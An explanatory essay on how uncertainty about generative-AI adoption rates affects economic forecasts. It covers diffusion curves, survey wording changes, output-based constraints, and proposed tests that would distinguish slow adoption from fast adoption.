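The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget projections for the US Congress, added AI to its forecast in February 2026. It expects US output to be 1% higher by 2036 than it would be without AI, according to *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (Bove, 2026). In its summary, CBO (2026) attributes faster productivity growth to wider adoption of generative AI but gives no adoption rate.

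The International Monetary Fund thinks AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to global growth in the medium term, depending partly on the pace of adoption (reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*). The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate that AI could add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth (cited in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*).

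The next table converts the annual figures into gains over ten years, on the assumption that they last that long.

| Forecast | What rises | Gain over ten years | Adoption data or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | TFP | About 0.7% | Firms adopt AI for 23% of exposed tasks |
| CBO, 2026 | Output | 1% | Wider adoption, no rate in the summary |
| Arnon, 2025 | TFP and output | 1.5% | RPS for 2024 and earlier technologies |
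| IMF, 2026 | Global output | 1–8% | Range depends partly on the pace of adoption |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | Labour productivity | 4–14% | Surveys of firms, three speeds of adoption |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | TFP | 5–14% | Range depends partly on assumed adoption |

The rows don't all measure the same thing. The OECD figures, for example, measure labour productivity, which also rises when firms buy more equipment per worker, so they will be higher than TFP figures for the same technology. The forecasts also aren't independent. Arnon and the OECD team both adapt Acemoglu's formula, and the World Bank (2026) lists Aghion and Bunel's work among the sources for its illustrative scenario.

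Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed a panel that included 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. Each group's median forecast was annual US growth of 2.5%, compared with 2.0% in a typical medium-run forecast from government and private forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the economists gave a 14% chance to very rapid AI progress by 2030. In that case, they expected growth of 3.5% in 2050, with a range from 1.0% to 7.0%.

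The panel did not work from a common adoption rate. The scenarios described what AI could do, and the researchers told respondents to consider separately whether regulation or practical difficulties might delay its use. Most of the disagreement was about the economic effects of capable AI, not how soon it would arrive. Those effects depend on adoption, so uncertainty about how fast AI spreads could explain much of the disagreement. Many economists mentioned slow, uneven diffusion when explaining their forecasts. If they based that view on a published adoption rate, any error in the rate would have affected their forecasts, even though the rate was not listed as an input.

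### How the starting point changes the timetable

New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as non-users become scarce. The standard description of this S-shape is the logistic curve, on which the odds of adoption (users divided by non-users) grow by the same percentage every year:

odds after *t* years = odds today × *g*^*t*

If the share of workers using generative AI rises from 31% to 41% in a year, roughly the RPS's pace up to November 2025, the odds rise from 0.45 to 0.69, so *g* is 1.55. A forecaster who applies the same growth to the BTOS's 18% will get a much later timetable.

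| Milestone | Years needed from 41% | Years needed from 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 5.9 | 8.5 |

Starting from 18% instead of 41% delays every milestone by about 2.6 years, the time the odds take to grow from 0.22 to 0.69 at this pace. But the 18% is a share of firms and the 41% is a share of workers, so they could both be correct on the same day. They aren't low and high estimates of one starting point, and the 2.6 years isn't a margin of error. A forecast of AI use should take both its level and its growth from surveys of the group it covers, whether firms or workers.

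An error in the timing of AI's effects would change a long-range forecast like Arnon's only moderately. He expects AI to add at most 0.2 percentage points to TFP growth in any year, so a 2.6-year delay would lower TFP by no more than about 0.5% at any date. By 2075 the difference would be around 0.1%, because he expects AI to add less than 0.04 points a year by then.

Errors in the growth rate can matter more than errors in the starting point. Weekly use in the RPS rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026, so the odds of use grew by only 33% a year. At that rate, it would take about four years to get from the lower starting point to the higher one.

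The curve's forecasts can also be wrong. Projected from November 2025, the curve gives 46% for May 2026 and 49% for August. The RPS recorded 45.2% and then 40.5%, so the forecast was close after six months but much too high after nine. August may have been an unusual survey wave, or adoption may have a ceiling well below 100%. Two data points can't show where the ceiling is, because a curve with a ceiling of 60% fits the rise from 31% to 41% equally well. That curve takes 1.2 years to get from 41% to 50% and never reaches 80%.

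### What splicing does to the estimated speed

Combining survey results from before and after a change in question wording, such as the BTOS rewording of November 2025, can make adoption look much faster than it is. In the St. Louis Fed figures, the rate was about 7% in early 2025 and 10% late in the year under the old wording, then 17% under the new one. Suppose both later figures come nine months after the first. The odds of adoption rise by 48% if the forecaster uses the 10% figure, and by 172% if the forecaster uses the 17% figure. On a logistic curve, the second increase implies that adoption is spreading 2.6 times as fast as the first does.

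Starting from 17%, the slower path reaches half of all firms after about three years and the faster one after 14 months. At the beginning of November 2026, the rate would be about 25% on the slower path and 41% on the faster one, and the Census Bureau found 25.0%. Such a close match is partly luck, but a forecaster who spliced the series would have been wrong by 16 points within a year.

### What total output can rule out

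Output data limit how much harm a wrong adoption rate can do. If statisticians measure output correctly, everything AI has added to production is already in the total, whether or not anyone admitted to using it. Finding more users doesn't increase that total. It only means that more people share the credit:

gain per user so far = total gain so far ÷ share of workers who use AI

Suppose AI has raised output by 0.6%, and that without it, its users would produce as much as other workers. The last column shows how much more output would rise if use spread to 80% of workers and each new user gained as much as existing users have.

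| Share of workers who use AI now | Gain per user so far | Gain still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| 40% | 1.5% | 0.6% |

Missing some AI users makes a forecast of the remaining gain too optimistic. If a forecaster believes that 20% of workers use AI and the true figure is 40%, the forecast will be three times too high.

A forecaster who starts from experiments will make the opposite error. If experiments show a gain of 3% per user, counting 20% of workers as users when 40% are gives a total gain so far of 0.6% instead of 1.2%. The same undercount can therefore make some forecasts too low and others too high.

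The constraint is weaker in practice because nobody knows how much of the total is due to AI. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US labour productivity grew by 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and by 2.4% a year since 2022. If productivity would have kept growing at the old pace without AI, AI has added at most 1.1 points a year. Imas describes a St. Louis Fed estimate within this limit, which suggests that generative AI has raised productivity by up to 1.1–1.3% in total since ChatGPT's release, or about 0.4 points a year over three years. But the estimate relies on workers' own reports of time saved. In Arnon's model, AI added only 0.01 points to growth in 2025.

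Economists also disagree about whether AI caused any of the acceleration. Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that AI's effects were finally visible, because output had held up while revised figures showed about 403,000 fewer jobs. Imas reports that Jason Furman, an economist who had been sceptical, came to agree that AI might be contributing.

CSIS attributes the acceleration in productivity mostly to firms shedding workers they had kept on during the pandemic. Output has grown at about its old pace, while growth in labour has slowed by 1.3 points a year. Consistent with this explanation, the industries that had kept the most surplus staff later cut back the most. AI could also produce this pattern by letting firms make the same amount with fewer people, but none of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries cut labour or became more productive. TFP, adjusted for how hard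 firms work their existing staff and equipment, rose by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

This is good evidence against a large AI boom before 2025, but much weaker evidence against a small or recent effect. The industry data end in 2024. The six exposure measures, one of which comes from Claude conversations, probably also track actual use poorly, which would make a real effect harder to find. The CBO forecast is only about 0.1 points a year, which a test like this could easily miss.

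Even a small forecasting error can be expensive, though. According to CSIS, a lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth moves the US federal deficit by about $300 billion over ten years. If the CBO had assumed twice as much adoption as actually occurs, half of the productivity gain it expects from AI would disappear and the government would borrow roughly $150 billion more. For comparison, the CBO projects a deficit of $1.9 trillion in 2026 alone. CSIS estimates that borrowing would rise by $2.2 trillion if the whole labour-driven part of the recent acceleration in productivity reversed. Misjudging the cause of that acceleration could therefore cost far more than misjudging how many people use AI.

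### When output misses part of the gain

The constraint fails when AI produces something valuable that output statistics leave out, such as better quality. In a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of 105,934 women, which Imas summarises, AI support cut radiologists' readings by 44% and raised the number of cancers detected from 262 to 338. Statisticians who measured output by the number of women screened would record the saving in labour but miss the extra cancers detected.

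GDP can also miss the benefits of free services. Someone who uses a free chatbot at home instead of paying a translator is better off, but recorded output falls. This matters less at work, because a firm that sells more thanks to a free tool still records the sales. GDP can also miss the value of new variety. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that the number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. They still estimate that readers could eventually gain 25–50% in consumer surplus, the difference between what people were willing to pay and what they paid.

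The third exception is the unrecorded investment in training and reorganisation behind the productivity J-curve. This probably has little to do with hidden use, because an employee who secretly drafts emails with a chatbot isn't reorganising the company, and managers who reorganise a firm around AI know that it's using AI. Unmeasured quality is a better reason to think hidden use has added more than the statistics show, because a report improved by hidden AI use can be more useful without raising anyone's sales. Workers who rest in the time they save are also better off, but output doesn't include that benefit.

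### The slow and fast readings

People who expect AI to spread slowly often start from the same adoption figures as those who expect rapid change. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", expect it to spread slowly. They think its effects will depend on how fast organisations can change, and they stress that most people use it lightly.

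Recent data give this view a good deal of support. Workers spent only 5.3% of their hours using generative AI in August 2026. Oxford Economics' *US AI tracker* (2026) finds that more than two-thirds of adopting firms use AI for just a few business functions, and concludes that the depth of adoption within firms is increasingly the measure to track. If the odds of using AI in a given working hour keep growing as fast as they did between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2026, workers will not use it for half of their hours until about 2036. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute panel also pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity.

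The St. Louis Fed notes that several early papers inferred slow AI diffusion among firms from the low BTOS rates. The survey's narrow wording had kept those rates down, so this evidence was weaker than it looked.

Those who expect faster change cite AI use that employers don't report, increasingly heavy use, and AI agents. Unreported use is the least convincing of these reasons. It means AI has spread further than employers report, but if output is measured roughly correctly, it also means that each user has gained less so far and that fewer people have yet to start using AI.

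More intensive use and the spread of agents are better arguments, because they could raise the gain per user. Brynjolfsson, in Imas's summary, describes most businesses as using AI for narrow tasks such as translation, while a small group of power users hand whole processes to agents and finish weeks of work in hours. Such a group would barely change an adoption rate. But if 1% of workers became three times as productive, output could rise by 2%, more than the 1.2% from 40% of workers gaining 3% each. This assumes that the rest of the firm can keep up and that somebody buys the extra output. Programmers are producing far more code, but this has so far led to only modestly more released software.

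Competition could also speed up adoption. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that even a modest advantage may be hard for a firm to give up once its rivals have it. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the task formula leaves out AI's effect on research, where even mild changes could double the rate of productivity growth. If so, the adoption rate among a small number of scientists and engineers might matter more than among everyone else, and no national survey would measure it well.

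### Observations that would separate them

An audit of hidden AI use would be more informative than another national adoption rate. Researchers could survey random samples of employees in each firm about their AI use, keep the answers from the employer, and link them to the firm's sales and staffing. If there were many hidden users and productivity growth was ordinary, forecasts of slow economic gains from AI would gain support, because AI would already be widespread and its measured benefits small. If there were few hidden users, flat productivity would be much weaker evidence about what AI can do, because most people would not yet be using it.

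National output data would also help. CSIS reports that US output grew by about 5% a year during the internet boom of 1995 to 2000, compared with a norm of 3%. If output accelerated similarly today, and the growth were concentrated in the industries where people use AI most, it would be hard to attribute to firms cutting surplus staff. Researchers would need to rank those industries by measured AI use instead of exposure scores.

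The share of working hours spent using AI gives a simpler test. At its recent pace, it would reach about 10% by mid-2028, so a figure of 20% by then would be strong evidence for the fast reading. A figure of 10% would be weaker evidence for the slow reading, because agents can do a lot of work unattended, which this measure would miss. Researchers would also have to count finished work, such as released software or resolved customer complaints.

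The most useful test might be to follow firms over time and compare the productivity gain from the first few tasks they give to AI with the gain from later ones. If the gains shrink, as Acemoglu expects, even a large undercount of current use would change long-range forecasts only a little. If the gains grow once a firm hands whole processes to AI, a forecast that multiplies the number of users by today's average gain will be too low, even if the number of users is accurate.
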